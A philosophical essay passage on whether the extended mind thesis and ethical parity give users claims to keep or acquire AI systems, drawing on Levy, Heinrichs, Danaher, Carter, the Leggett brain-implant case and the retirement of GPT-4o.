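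Companies could also abuse the distinction between extension and autonomy. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn regulators against controlling only autonomous systems, since companies could then put a person in front of a system to get round the rules. A clerk who approves several hundred of an agent's decisions in an hour is not the agent's user, just as the app was not Digital Andy's user. If extended minds received special protection, companies would have a further reason to create jobs like the clerk's.

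A regulator who wants to know whether a model is part of anyone's mind needs evidence about its users. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that the user is often the only one with evidence of whether a system extends her mind, gives her useful support or has become a harmful dependency. This is a good reason to hear from users before restricting a system they rely on, but a weaker reason to accept their verdict, because someone in a harmful dependency may be as sure that the system is part of her as Otto would be about his notebook.

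## Whether parts of a mind outside the body deserve the same protection

Even if Helen's glasses are part of her mind, switching them off might be much less serious than damaging her brain. The extended mind thesis is a claim about what minds consist of, so a conclusion about how to treat them also needs a moral premise. Step 3 adds the premise that the protection minds have covers their parts, wherever those parts are.

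### Levy's two principles

Levy set out ethical parity in his book *Neuroethics* (2007), when philosophers were arguing mainly about psychiatric drugs and brain stimulation. Many people found these methods more troubling than psychotherapy or memory tricks because they act on the brain directly. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (2007), Levy replied that if minds extend beyond the skull, nobody can object to an intervention merely because it happens inside the skull. The ethical question is then which interventions in people's minds to allow, including changes to their surroundings, and on what conditions.

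Levy's book gives the idea in two versions. The strong version is that, because the mind extends into the environment, altering an outside prop that someone thinks with is morally equivalent to altering her brain, other things being equal. The weak version makes the two equivalent only "to the precise extent" that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in its environment. A defender of embedded cognition could accept the weak version, since it does not require the prop to be part of the mind. Heinrichs (2017) writes in *Against Strong Ethical Parity* that Levy believes the strong version but is willing to settle for the weak one throughout the book.

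Suppose we object to erasing Inga's memory of the museum's address for three reasons: she could no longer find her way there, nobody asked her, and the procedure might injure her in other ways. Tearing the page out of Otto's notebook also leaves him unable to find the museum, and nobody asked him either, but it carries no risk of brain injury. On the weak principle, the two acts are equally bad apart from that risk.

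Parity could mean that we should treat notebooks more carefully or that we should worry less about brains. Danaher, in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, observes that Levy wants both. Levy uses the strong principle to make people more relaxed about direct brain enhancement, and the weak one to alert them to the ethics of manipulating someone's environment. The argument about AI needs the more protective reading, but parity alone does not guarantee it, because a government could treat brains and devices equally by protecting brains less.

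### The premise that every part matters equally

Heinrichs shows that the strong principle depends on the unstated premise that "all contributors to the workings of a mind are on par" in moral value, or in their claim to protection. Without this premise, someone could agree that Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still deny that it deserves the same protection as his brain.

Heinrichs uses Clark and Chalmers's Tetris player to test whether parts of a mind outside the body deserve the same protection as those inside it. The device that rotates shapes for her may be part of her mind, but it only helps her play a computer game. Gamers already buy mice with extra programmable buttons, which may make an older player as quick as a much younger one, and nobody thinks these mice have special moral importance. Heinrichs doubts that implanting such a device would give it much more moral importance.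 The player's brain tissue is different because it belongs to a being who can be happy and suffer.

Clark's other example is a baseball fielder running to catch a fly ball. The fielder adjusts his running so that the ball keeps appearing to move in a straight line, rather than calculating its path. Clark describes this as an equilibrium that couples the player and the world. Knocking the ball off course would break the rules of the game, but interfering with the fielder's visual cortex would probably be a criminal assault.

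The ball contributes to the fielder's thinking, so it is a counterexample to the premise as Heinrichs words it. A defender of the strong principle could exclude the ball by claiming equal value only for parts of the mind, since hardly anyone thinks the ball is one. But this narrower premise fails even for parts of the brain. Danaher notes in *The Extended Mind, Ethical Parity and the Replaceability Criterion* (2018), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that destroying one of his neurons would hardly be an ethical tragedy. If parts of the brain differ this much in importance, being part of a mind cannot by itself determine how much protection something deserves.

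Levy did include the qualifier "other things equal", and a defender could use it to answer all these cases by arguing that the gadget matters less than the brain tissue because it does less for the player, and that the neuron likewise matters less than the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories. The qualifier makes the strong principle hard to refute but also hard to use, because anyone applying it must first compare the reasons for protecting the brain with the reasons for protecting the device to find out which things are equal. The weak principle already requires that comparison, and it doesn't depend on the claim that the mind extends beyond the body.

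In a 2008 paper that Heinrichs discusses, the philosopher Joel Anderson defends a narrower kind of parity. He holds that two devices are morally equivalent, other things being equal, if they perform the same function and intrude equally little on their user's attention, whether they are inside or outside the body. Heinrichs thinks Anderson would probably extend this to brain tissue. The principle would then protect Otto's notebook, which serves as his memory, but Heinrichs points out that most outside aids do something the brain does not. Helen's glasses recognise faces, as her brain once did, but a system that searches ten thousand documents for a lawyer does something no brain has done, so a principle about equal functions does not settle whether it deserves protection.

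### Value that comes from the person

Heinrichs's second argument against strong parity is that all the moral value of an outside prop is derivative, even when the prop is part of a mind. Otto's notebook matters because it matters to Otto, but his own moral value does not come from what he contributes to the notebook. Heinrichs concludes that ethical parity is "out of the question from the beginning."

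This conclusion is premature. Danaher replies that if the mind extends, outside props may be proper parts of the person and share her original value. A simpler reply is that a hippocampus also seems to get its value from the person it belongs to. Heinrichs himself allows that derivative value can be high enough to give someone an absolute claim to a device. In any case, step 3 concerns a right held by Helen, not by her glasses.

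The difference matters more when a device works against its user. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) proposes a right with two layers. The first protects the person's body-bound mind, including from her own device, and the second protects the device from tampering by outsiders. When the two conflict, the person comes first, because a device that manipulates its user undermines the source of its own moral value. If the maker of Helen's glasses began using them to steer her towards certain shops, a regulator who stopped this would be protecting her mental integrity, even though doing so would alter part of her mind.

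Cassinadri also denies that the right protects every part of a mind. He compares two patients with epilepsy who received the same type of brain implant in a clinical trial to warn them of coming seizures. One patient felt that the implant had become part of her. The other had always preferred to pretend that her epilepsy did not exist, and the warnings made her feel sick all the time and no longer in control. Both implants met common tests for cognitive extension, such as closeness to the brain and constant interaction with it. Cassinadri therefore restricts the right to devices that extend the self as well as the mind. For a device to extend the self, the user must accept it as her own and be able to judge whether it serves her aims.

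His restriction gives a sensible result for the two patients, but it makes protection depend partly on how users feel about their devices. Someone may wholeheartedly accept a companion chatbot that harms her. The requirement that she be able to judge its influence is meant to exclude such cases, but it is hardest to meet for people like Helen, whose illness affects their judgement. Whether or not that requirement works, step 3 is no longer true of every part of a mind, and a defender has to say which parts deserve protection and why.

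### How brains differ from devices

In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, DeMarco and Ford (2014) reject the strong version of Levy's ethical parity principle and argue against using the extended mind thesis to support it. They keep a substantially modified form of the weak version. Drawing on them and other critics, Danaher describes several differences between memory in the brain and memory in a device. He regards these differences as facts about present brains and devices that could change, not as differences in principle.

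Human memories change when people recall them, and they affect what people notice, want and plan, whereas a notebook entry stays the same until someone alters it. Tampering with a memory in the brain can therefore affect thinking throughout a person's mind, while tampering with a notebook usually has more limited effects. AI systems narrow this gap somewhat. An assistant that has worked with someone for years may use a single note in hundreds of later suggestions, so a false entry could do widespread damage. But the damage still reaches the person through what they read or hear, and they have some chance of noticing it.

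Another difference concerns consciousness. Buller (2025) argues in *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis* that mental integrity mainly concerns conscious processes that belong to the person as a whole. On the most influential account of the extended mind, the processes that can extend outside the body are unconscious. They include beliefs that the person is not thinking about at the time, and they belong to her cognitive system more than to her as a whole. Buller concludes that accepting the extended mind thesis might add only modestly to the threat that neurotechnology poses to mental integrity.

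His argument explains why tearing a page from Otto's notebook seems so unlike putting a voice in his head. However, it would also imply that some serious interferences with the brain are minor. If someone erased Inga's memories of her childhood while she slept, she would lose only things she was not thinking about at the time. It would still be a terrible thing to do to her, because of what she could no longer recall, enjoy or understand once she woke. Stored information matters because it affects a person's later conscious life, and information in a device can affect that life too. The location of consciousness is therefore a reason to measure harm by what happens to the person, but it does not show that harm through a device must be small.

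The boundary of the body is a harder difference to dismiss. Heinrichs argues that people have rights to both bodily and mental integrity, and that both rights protect the parts of the brain. He imagines a hearing implant that a child receives early in life and that nobody could later replace. Tampering with it would harm its owner as much as tampering with a natural cochlea. An equally irreplaceable device outside the body would deserve almost as much protection as a part of the brain, but would lack the protection due to a part of the body.

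This is consistent with his remark that implanting a gaming gadget would hardly add to its value, provided that the body affects how bad the interference is and not how valuable the gadget is. Removing an implant means cutting its owner open, while taking her glasses does not. On the weak principle, then, reasons such as pain, infection and the violation of her body apply only to the brain, while reasons such as lost abilities and lack of consent also apply to the glasses.

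### Whether replaceable parts matter less

Heinrichs relies most on replaceability. He argues that a contributor to someone's thinking is generally more important if nothing else could take its place. He considers replaceability both during a task and in the longer run. A scholar's copy of Aristotle is replaceable even while he is counting how often Aristotle uses a word, because he would hardly hesitate if someone swapped it for another edition with the same page numbers. Pencil and paper are replaceable in the longer run, because with some practice people could multiply using ten-sided dice.

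He also uses replaceability to classify outside aids. If a person could do the same thinking in her head, the aid is a mere tool, like the scrap of paper on which she adds up a short bill. If she needs some outside aid but could use another, it is a scaffold. Only an irreplaceable aid is a good candidate for part of her mind. By this standard, Otto's notebook is a scaffold, because he could use photographs or tattoos instead, as the hero of *Memento* does.

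Heinrichs judges whether an object is replaceable by what is available now, so its moral importance can change as technology improves. Taking a blind man's cane is a serious wrong today, but if artificial retinas became common, offering him a cane instead might be an insult. By this standard, an AI user has a stronger claim to years of personal records than to the model that searches them.

Danaher largely agrees with Heinrichs but doubts that replaceability matters so much. He begins with *Altered Carbon*, a television series in which people store their minds digitally and can move to a new body when the old one dies. Violence becomes a sport in that world because nobody has to die from it. If the seriousness of destroying something depends on how easily its owner can replace it, good replacements might make it a minor matter to destroy an arm or the part of the brain that recognises faces,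 which most people find hard to accept.

Danaher suggests distinguishing things with intrinsic value, such as a beloved dog whose death a new dog does not make up for, from things with instrumental value, such as a dropped fork that a clean one can replace. He is inclined to think that parts of the mind are more like forks, and matter because they support a person's activities and identity. If so, attachment to one's original brain parts would be irrational in a world of perfect replacements. Attacking someone in that world would still be wrong, though perhaps less wrong than it is now.

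Replaceability works better as a measure of loss than as a test of wrongdoing. Suppose a burglar breaks into Helen's flat and swaps her glasses for an identical pair containing the same data. She has lost nothing, but he has still wronged her by deciding what she will see and remember through. Swapping a piece of her brain would wrong her more, however good the replacement. People object to this because they care about controlling their own minds, and that reason also applies to her glasses, though more weakly.

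Some users of companion chatbots say that no other model can replace the one they lost, as an owner might say of a dog that died. Their grief may be real and a good reason for a provider to act gently. But they are grieving a relationship with something they regard as separate from themselves, so their grief is poor evidence that they have lost part of their own minds.

### Two phones and a brain injury

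Comparisons between phones and brains often change several things at once. Danaher compares smashing a woman's phone when she has a duplicate with destroying her hippocampus. He is right that destroying her hippocampus is far worse, but it would take away her ability to form lasting memories, while smashing the phone would destroy only a copy of some information. Henry Molaison, who had part of his hippocampus removed in the 1950s to treat epilepsy, lived afterwards in what Danaher calls "a perpetual present." A fairer comparison would keep the loss of memory the same in both cases.

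Ruth is a parish priest who has trouble remembering names. For six years she has kept notes on her phone about four hundred parishioners, with details such as whose husband has died and who is not speaking to her sister. When Ruth describes someone she has just run into at the church door, an AI assistant finds the right note, and she trusts it without hesitation. We can assume that if anything outside the body can be part of a person's mind, these notes are part of Ruth's.

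Suppose that a man with a grudge against the church smashes her phone, but she has a full backup. By the next morning she has a new phone with every note restored. She has lost a day and the price of a phone, but none of her notes are permanently gone. The harm would have been worse if he had smashed the phone ten minutes before a funeral, when she needed to know which of the mourners were the dead man's children, because she could not have restored the backup in time.

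Now suppose there was no backup. Ruth has lost six years of knowledge about people who depend on her. She can start new notes and will relearn some of it, but she may never recover what she was told by people who have since died.

Finally, suppose that Ruth had memorised everything and kept no notes. The man strikes her on the head, and the injury erases exactly the same facts but leaves her able to learn new ones. A real brain injury would probably damage other abilities too. Even without that damage, the injury is worse than the loss of the phone without a backup, because the man has attacked her body and put her life at risk. She may also miss the feeling of recognising people. But in both cases she loses the same knowledge and can no longer have the same conversations.

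For Ruth's memory, then, losing the phone without a backup is closer to the brain injury than to losing the phone with a backup. Yet both phones had the same role in her thinking until the man smashed them. If being part of her mind determined how serious the damage was, the two losses should have been similarly serious.

A defender of the extended mind could answer that the notes, not the phone, were part of Ruth's mind. With a backup, the notes survived, so nobody destroyed any part of her. This answer is fair and gives the right result. But a follower of Rupert, who thinks that none of this was ever in Ruth's mind, would rank the three cases in the same order by asking what she lost, for how long, and whether anyone hurt her. So we could decide how seriously to take the damage without first settling where Ruth's mind ends.

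### Damaging a device and reading its contents

J. Adam Carter and Palermos argued in 2016 that compromising someone's computer might be a personal assault. Palermos restates the argument in *Mind my extended mind* (2023), a post for Cardiff University. If someone works through a problem in continuous two-way interaction with her laptop, the laptop may be part of her mind. Breaking it or infecting it with malicious software, which we normally consider damage to property, would then damage an aspect of her person. Doing so deliberately could count as assault.

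Palermos's book *Cyborg Rights* (2025) develops the case for giving parts of a mind outside the body the same protection, with separate chapters on mental privacy, mental integrity and personal integrity. *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (Capriati, 2026) quotes the book's central inference: "if artefacts extend minds, they also extend persons." Palermos concludes that intentionally damaging such an extension is assault. He argues that even if Otto's notes are not beliefs, Otto's mind extends because his whole process of storing and retrieving information does.

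Moving from beliefs to processes avoids some objections to the extended mind, but it makes the charge of assault harder to justify. On Heinrichs's account, an outside object can be part of a mental process only while that process is going on. Ruth's phone would be part of her remembering while she looked someone up, but not while she slept. Yet if there is no backup, smashing the phone while she sleeps is as bad for her as smashing it while she is using it. A defender of the process account therefore needs to explain why destroying a resource between uses is an attack on the person. The obvious explanation is that she will need it tomorrow, but a defender of embedded cognition could say the same.

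The step from minds to persons also needs support. Cassinadri's second patient had a device that satisfied some common tests for being part of her mind, but she experienced it as an intrusion on herself. Even if the step succeeds, assault is an awkward model for most restrictions on AI. It fits what a vandal does, or someone who writes a virus, because they intend damage. A company that closes a service or a parliament that bans a model may harm users more than a vandal would, but it isn't attacking them. Palermos himself calls the proposed change in the law highly contentious and says that more work is needed on how to decide which devices count.

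He also claims that if someone's phone is part of her mind, the information on it may be "mental data" that deserves the same privacy protection as the contents of her brain. He considers making this protection absolute, or having companies encrypt the data so well that nobody could access it, even if the law demanded it. He accepts that this could do serious harm, for example by hindering police who are trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

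According to Capriati, *Cyborg Rights* compares getting into someone's phone with reading their mind. In 2023 researchers used brain scans and AI to reconstruct the content of people's thoughts, though not word for word, and the method worked only if the person cooperated at length. Someone who gets into a phone can read everything on it without the owner's help. Palermos concludes that people should fear this more than brain scans.

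Capriati objects that most people would find it worse for a stranger to read their thoughts than to read their files, and he thinks they have a reason. Thoughts never fit perfectly into language, and people value them partly for that. Files already consist of words, pictures or sounds, which is why people can copy them between devices. Capriati thinks it wiser to keep the two categories distinct, and questions whether the law should treat manipulating a device like manipulating a mind through torture.

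The reaction Capriati describes could be mere habit. Levy would call it the prejudice in favour of what is inside the skull that he set out to challenge. Some thoughts are also already in words, like a telephone number or a sentence rehearsed before an argument, and reading those without permission would still be an outrage. A better explanation might be that people can choose what they write down but not what crosses their minds. This difference is smaller for someone who types half-formed worries into a chatbot than for someone who keeps an address book.

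Capriati's objection is mainly about other people reading what a device stores, whereas the case against restrictions on AI is about losing access to the device. His own example shows that losing a device can be far more dangerous than losing a thought, even if the device is much less intimate and its contents less private. A walker is on a mountaintop as darkness falls and the cold sets in. She has a vague memory of the way down, but her phone has recorded every step of the route, so she would rather lose the memory than the phone.

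### Claims that depend on the loss

The weak principle can account for all of these cases. Helen has a strong claim, because without her glasses she loses abilities she uses every hour and cannot exercise any other way. The Tetris player has only a slight claim to her gadget, as does someone who could switch to another chatbot the same day. Other claims can fall anywhere in between, which fits the evidence that integration is a matter of degree. Step 3 should then be restated as the claim that outside aids to thinking deserve protection to the extent that our reasons for protecting minds apply to them. The justification required for a restriction in step 5 would also vary with what the person stands to lose.

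Heinrichs gives an example of how little the metaphysics may add. Fenton and Alpert (2008) considered people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed and might be able to communicate through a computer connected to the brain. They described the computer as part of the user's extended mind and argued that society has a duty to provide it. But their argument depends on how much autonomy and quality of life these patients would gain, so someone could accept its essential steps without accepting the extended mind thesis.

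The thesis might still add something where a person loses nothing he would notice. In Tesink and colleagues' example, someone removes a page from Otto's notebook, but a friend takes him to the museum anyway. The weak principle can also explain why removing the page is wrong, though. If part of our objection to secretly erasing Inga's memories is that nobody else should decide what she remembers, the same objection applies to Otto's notebook. The thesis can, however, put such an act in a more serious category before anyone has measured the harm. That would be useful if we could easily tell which systems are parts of minds, but with AI it is usually easier to find out what a user can no longer do.

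Opponents of restrictions who appeal to the weak principle must accept that it also gives reasons for regulation. If a company may not secretly alter its customers' brains, it should not be free to secretly alter the assistants they think with. Danaher worries about apps that recommend the right action without helping people understand why it is right, and about users whose own moral judgement fades as they rely on such apps. If a drug had these effects on the brain, many people would want controls on its sale. On the weak principle, some of the same reasons for controls apply to an app with these effects.

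The principle also covers much more than AI. If the justification for a restriction must be in proportion to the loss it causes, as Bye and Kuhlmann also hold, a person may have a claim to her hearing aid, to the medicine that helps her concentrate, or to daily visits from a carer who reminds her of her plans. These claims can be very strong. But governments already restrict dangerous medicines, and patients who depend on them can demand exceptions or time to find an alternative without claiming that the medicines are part of their minds.

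## Losing a system already in use and being refused a new one

In November 2010 a surgeon in Melbourne placed a strip of sixteen electrodes on the surface of Rita Leggett's brain. Leggett was 49, medication had never controlled her epilepsy, and she had joined a trial of an implant that its maker, NeuroVista, hoped would predict seizures. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes how computers analysed her brain recordings until they could detect the patterns that came before a seizure. A light on a unit she carried then warned her about fifteen minutes ahead, giving her time to take medication. She had no seizures while she had the implant, but the device worked this well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. Leggett, who appears in the medical literature as Patient R, came to feel that she and the device had become one.

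In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money. The people running the trial let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could, but without the company nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected, so surgeons took it out. When Kenneally visited her six years later, Leggett wept as soon as they began to talk about it. Cassinadri compares her with Hannah Galvin, who had the same device and was greatly relieved to lose it.

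Leggett's case is a good test of step 4, the claim that separating someone from an external part of her mind interferes with her mind. Tesink and colleagues apply the same reasoning to it as to Otto's torn page. If her mind was entirely in her brain, removing the implant might even seem to free her mind from a constant influence, and any infringement would lie in the anguish that followed. If the implant had become part of her mind, the removal itself could infringe her right.

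Someone who prefers embedded cognition to the extended mind thesis can still hold that Leggett had a claim to keep the implant. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, analyse her case on both views and conclude that either one obliges a trial's sponsors and investigators to keep maintaining implants that play a significant role in patients' agency and sense of self. They think the extended mind thesis supports stricter obligations, because it fits Leggett's own description of the device and identifies a further kind of harm.

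Her case also differs from most uses of AI because removing her device required surgery, and taking Helen's glasses does not. But the implant only read Leggett's brain. It signaled what it detected with a light, which she had to see and act on, much as Otto has to read his notebook. An ordinary phone with the same information could have given her the same warning.

### Prisons and confiscated phones

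Tesink and colleagues also apply their reasoning to criminal punishment. Some scholars have discussed offering offenders a shorter sentence in exchange for treatments that act on the brain. A common objection is that such treatments threaten mental integrity more directly than prison does. But prison separates people from their phones, their homes and the people they live with. Tesink and colleagues reason that if some of these are parts of an offender's mind, he may lose "a considerable part of his mind" by going to prison. Imprisonment could then infringe his mental integrity in the same way as the treatment, though the seriousness of each infringement would depend on its further effects. The treatment might still be worse for other reasons, such as the right to bodily integrity.

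A defender of step 4 could accept this. The right to mental integrity can be outweighed, and prison already overrides other important rights. But prison officers take phones from nearly everyone who arrives, and no court offers any justification for this beyond the reasons for the sentence. If those reasons are enough, the justification that step 5 demands is much easier to supply than it first seemed. The same would be true of a hospital ward that locks phones away at night, or a school that took Lewis's device during an exam.

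Another response is to deny that separation is interference. Tesink and colleagues consider interference clearest when someone intentionally changes a person's mental states by physically altering what those states consist of. Tearing a page out of Otto's notebook is such a case, whereas locking the notebook in a prison storeroom leaves every page as it was. But a drug that blocked all of Inga's memories for two years would obviously interfere with her mind, even if it didn't damage the cells that store them. If Otto's notebook is his memory, two years without it would do something similar to him, so a defender of step 4 can reasonably count long separations as interference.

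The word "intentionally" is harder to apply. Prison officers intend to take the phone, but they don't usually intend to take anyone's memory. A government that bans a dangerous model is likewise trying to reduce the danger, and any loss to people who think with the model is a side effect. Scholars disagree about whether the mental effects of prison are intended, and Tesink and colleagues set that dispute aside. A government still has to justify a side effect it can foresee, but most people would ask for a stronger justification if it were trying to change how its citizens think.

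Cassinadri's version of the right avoids much of the awkwardness, because it covers only interferences that lack consent, bypass the person's reasoning and cause mental harm. A burglar who hardly misses his confiscated phone would have no complaint under it, but Leggett would have one, since Cassinadri describes the harms in that case as severe and irreversible. Cassinadri also discusses a test from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, in which the significance of an interference depends on how many mental states it affects, how central they are to the person, and how large and permanent the change is. Cassinadri says no clear threshold has emerged from this test, but it does distinguish the confiscated phone from Leggett's implant.

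### Why a first-time user has a weaker claim

Suppose Leggett had a neighbour with the same kind of epilepsy, who applied for the trial and did not get a place. The neighbour needed the implant as much as Leggett did, and she never had one, while Leggett had hers for three years. But nobody took anything from the neighbour's mind, so the reasoning about Patient R gives her no right to one.

The right to bodily integrity likewise protects a healthy person's kidneys but doesn't entitle a patient with kidney failure to a new kidney. He may well have a strong claim to treatment, but it comes from his need. Step 6, the claim to acquire a system, needs some support of that kind.

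Preventing someone from acquiring an ability can still be a serious wrong. Parents who refused to let their child learn to read would take nothing out of her mind, but they would wrong her badly, because she needs to read to live well and they owe her an education. Someone who locates the whole mind in the brain can give this explanation too. Keeping someone from a powerful new tool might seem comparable if people are by nature builders of hybrid minds, as Clark believes, but the wrong done to the child can be explained more simply, without that belief.

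Having an extended mind may not be good for people in general. Matilda Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, notes that extension makes a person more vulnerable. The skull protects the brain, but a part of the mind outside it needs guarding against theft, damage and unwanted changes. In an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* that she discusses, most people have an implant that records everything they see and hear. The main character, obsessed with whether his wife has been unfaithful, keeps replaying his recordings and eventually cuts the implant out. If the implant was part of his mind, he destroyed part of his mind, which Carter thinks was in his interests. She therefore does not argue that people have a general interest in extending their minds.

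### Need and equality

The most obvious basis for a first-time user's claim is disability. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to promote the availability of assistive technology, giving priority to affordable technology. It also treats refusing reasonable accommodation as discrimination, unless the accommodation would impose a disproportionate burden. On this approach, Helen has a claim to her glasses because without them she cannot recognise her family or go out safely. A woman with the same illness who has never worn such glasses has the same claim, and neither woman needs to show that the glasses are part of her mind.

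Bye and Kuhlmann describe another group with this kind of need. Some autistic people and others whose thinking differs from the norm report that talking with an AI system suits them because they do not have to interpret faces, guess at implied meanings or hide their natural behavior. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that without AI, many such users would stay silent rather than talk with another person. If that is right, a rule that kept new users away from conversational AI could harm some of them as much as losing access harms existing users.

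A claim from need is a claim to be able to do something, so any device that serves the purpose equally well satisfies it. If three companies make suitable glasses, Helen's neighbour has no special claim to any one company's product. The claim also does not help the lawyer who wants a better model to search ten thousand documents, unless she too has a disability that the model would make up for.

Some authors hold that the right to mental integrity itself includes a claim to be provided with help. Cassinadri reports that Wajnerman-Paz and colleagues include a right to interventions that restore mental functions, sustain them and promote their proper development. He objects that this depends on a standard of normal mental function, and that human abilities vary too much for there to be a natural one. AI could make the problem worse. If most people worked with systems that remember everything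 for them, an ordinary human memory might look like a deficit, and a right to restoration could gradually become a right to whatever most people have.

A more direct argument for access appeals to equal opportunity. Rafael Yuste and colleagues include equal access to mental augmentation in their list of proposed rights for the mind. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) treats access to the tools that people think with as "a fundamental social right", which could include free or subsidised devices and publicly funded AI. Stronge fears a society divided between people whose minds extend into good technology and people whose minds do not.

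Equality alone is a poor argument against bans, though, because a government that gives a powerful model to nobody treats everyone equally. The argument is stronger against rules that let some people use a model and keep others out, since equality requires a good reason for where the rule draws the line. Stronge also calls for public ownership, democratic oversight of design and limits on manipulative features, which would restrict providers in order to widen access for users.

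Carter develops the fullest argument from equality. As a relational egalitarian, she thinks justice requires people to treat one another as equals, without domination or oppression, and is not mainly about giving everyone equal shares. Treating someone as an equal means giving her important interests due weight. Carter argues that if the extended mind thesis is true, everyone has two such interests. The first is in surroundings that support the thinking a person needs to pursue what she values. The second is in what Carter calls extended mental authenticity, which means that any outside things already part of a person's mind remain hers and that nobody turns them into something she would reject on reflection.

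The second interest protects Otto's notebook once he has it. The first explains why getting a notebook was good for him, so it can apply to acquiring a system as well as keeping one. However, Carter derives the first interest from the observation that people rely on outside things to think, which she describes as virtually impossible to deny and which Rupert would accept. She presents both interests as implications of the extended mind thesis, but the one that helps a first-time user would hold even if the thesis were false.

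An interest is also weaker than a right. Carter points out that having this interest doesn't settle how much it weighs in a given case or whether a particular claim based on it is legitimate. Suppose a model would help thousands of people think better but would also help a few make weapons. The people those weapons threaten are equals too, and their interest in staying alive counts for at least as much. A defender of step 6 who wants something stronger than an interest that must be weighed against others could turn to cognitive liberty, from which the legal scholar Nita Farahany derives a right of access.

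Carter's argument is more demanding when someone already depends on her surroundings. Carter discusses the British practice of moving people with dementia out of their homes against their will to receive care. Clark had described patients of a memory clinic in St Louis who kept living independently, against their doctors' expectations, because they had arranged their homes to make up for what they could no longer remember. Moving such a person takes away much of what she thinks with, even if all her belongings go with her. Carter does not rule out such moves, but she wants a high standard of justification and strict checks on the officials who decide. A government that proposed to withdraw Helen's glasses could reasonably be held to a similar standard.

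### The retirement of GPT-4o

Private companies take away far more AI systems than governments do. The best-known case is GPT-4o, a warm and flattering model that many ChatGPT users preferred to its successors. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, the company gave users fifteen days' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into newer models, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

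OpenAI did not say how many people that was. Bye and Kuhlmann cite an estimate of 800,000, which is 0.1 per cent of 800 million. But a daily figure leaves out anyone who used the model only once or twice a week. If the percentage also included people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. In any case, we can infer little from a small percentage about how much each person lost. Carter makes the same point about the phone maker LG, which announced in 2025 that it would end software updates for all its phones. LG had a good commercial reason, since few people still used the phones, but that did not reduce the loss to any one of them.

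According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, users kept their existing conversations, which continued with newer models, and the customised assistants they had built on GPT-4o moved to the closest equivalent. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in such assistants until 3 April. The model also remained available to software developers through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI could therefore still run it, but an ordinary subscriber would have needed some technical skill to use it.

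Bye and Kuhlmann see the retirement as an example of institutions treating what users say as a symptom. When people described what they had lost, others cited their accounts as evidence of unhealthy dependence. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, much of the users' complaint was that the platform had drawn them into long, continuous exchanges and then taken those exchanges away. The same reasoning applies to limits on models that remain available. ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks and sends some sensitive messages to a different model. When a conversation grows too long, providers commonly summarise it or advise the user to start again. Memory features preserve facts about the user but, in Bye and Kuhlmann's view, not the working environment that the user and the system had built up. They argue that all of these can disrupt a person's reasoning, even if the system only supports that reasoning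 from outside.

This makes interference very broad. Any change to a product that people think with could count, even a faster version that some of them dislike. A limit that was there from the start also differs from one the provider adds later. Someone who starts using a chatbot that already caps the length of conversations has not lost longer ones, although she may have a good argument that the provider should offer them. Bye and Kuhlmann's case is strongest when a provider encourages a way of working, people come to depend on it, and the provider then changes it without explanation.

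Their remedies are more modest than their description of the problem, and would not prevent a provider from retiring a model. They want platforms to keep a public register of changes to how their systems handle conversations, with the evidence for each change. They also want users to be able to control what the system retains between sessions, challenge restrictions on their own use, and learn the actual grounds for those restrictions.

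### What a provider owes

Whether a provider owes its users continued service or only a decent ending depends partly on how they came to rely on it. NeuroVista and the investigators asked Leggett to let them put a device in her head and tuned it to her brain. She could not have arranged for another company to take it over. People who lead someone into this kind of reliance owe her duties that a stranger does not, just as a guide who has taken a walker halfway up a mountain may not go home because the fee has run out. These duties do not depend on whether the device was part of her mind.

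For most users who lose access to a chatbot, notice, a copy of their data and a reasonable substitute should be enough. *Consent in flux* draws on Aas and Wasserman's distinction between a device that remains an external tool and one that a person has incorporated into herself. Losing an external tool matters no more than losing a keyboard that can be replaced. A subscriber who used GPT-4o to polish her emails was in roughly this position, since she could switch to a newer model the same day. By this standard, OpenAI provided most of what it owed her.

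The length of the notice is harder to defend. Fifteen days is about what Limitless gave its users to download their records, and far less than the two months Mem allowed. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations some older models for a limited period so that they can adapt their work, which suggests that the company could have done more for individuals. Someone who had spent a year with GPT-4o developing a novel or a way of managing her day might also have needed time to learn how the new model differed.

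Helen's provider would owe her much more. Two months' notice that her glasses will stop working is of little use if she cannot remember it, and a file of her data would not help her find the bathroom. The provider should have a duty to keep the glasses running, but only until she has another device and has learned to use it, which may require someone to teach her.

No company can promise to run a system forever. It may go bankrupt, as NeuroVista did, and a right against a bankrupt company is worth very little unless somebody has already set money aside. Regulators could require makers of devices like Helen's to set aside that money or arrange for another firm to take over. A company may also discover that its system is hurting people. It cannot then owe them the system unchanged, but it should still help them through the loss.

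Carter doubts that compensation for lost access is enough when software has become part of someone's mind, and she suggests justice might require public ownership of the servers. Public ownership would give users a vote on some decisions about access. But a public body would also have to retire old models, fix dangerous ones and work within a budget, so some users would still lose a system they preferred.

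### What happens when people lose AI

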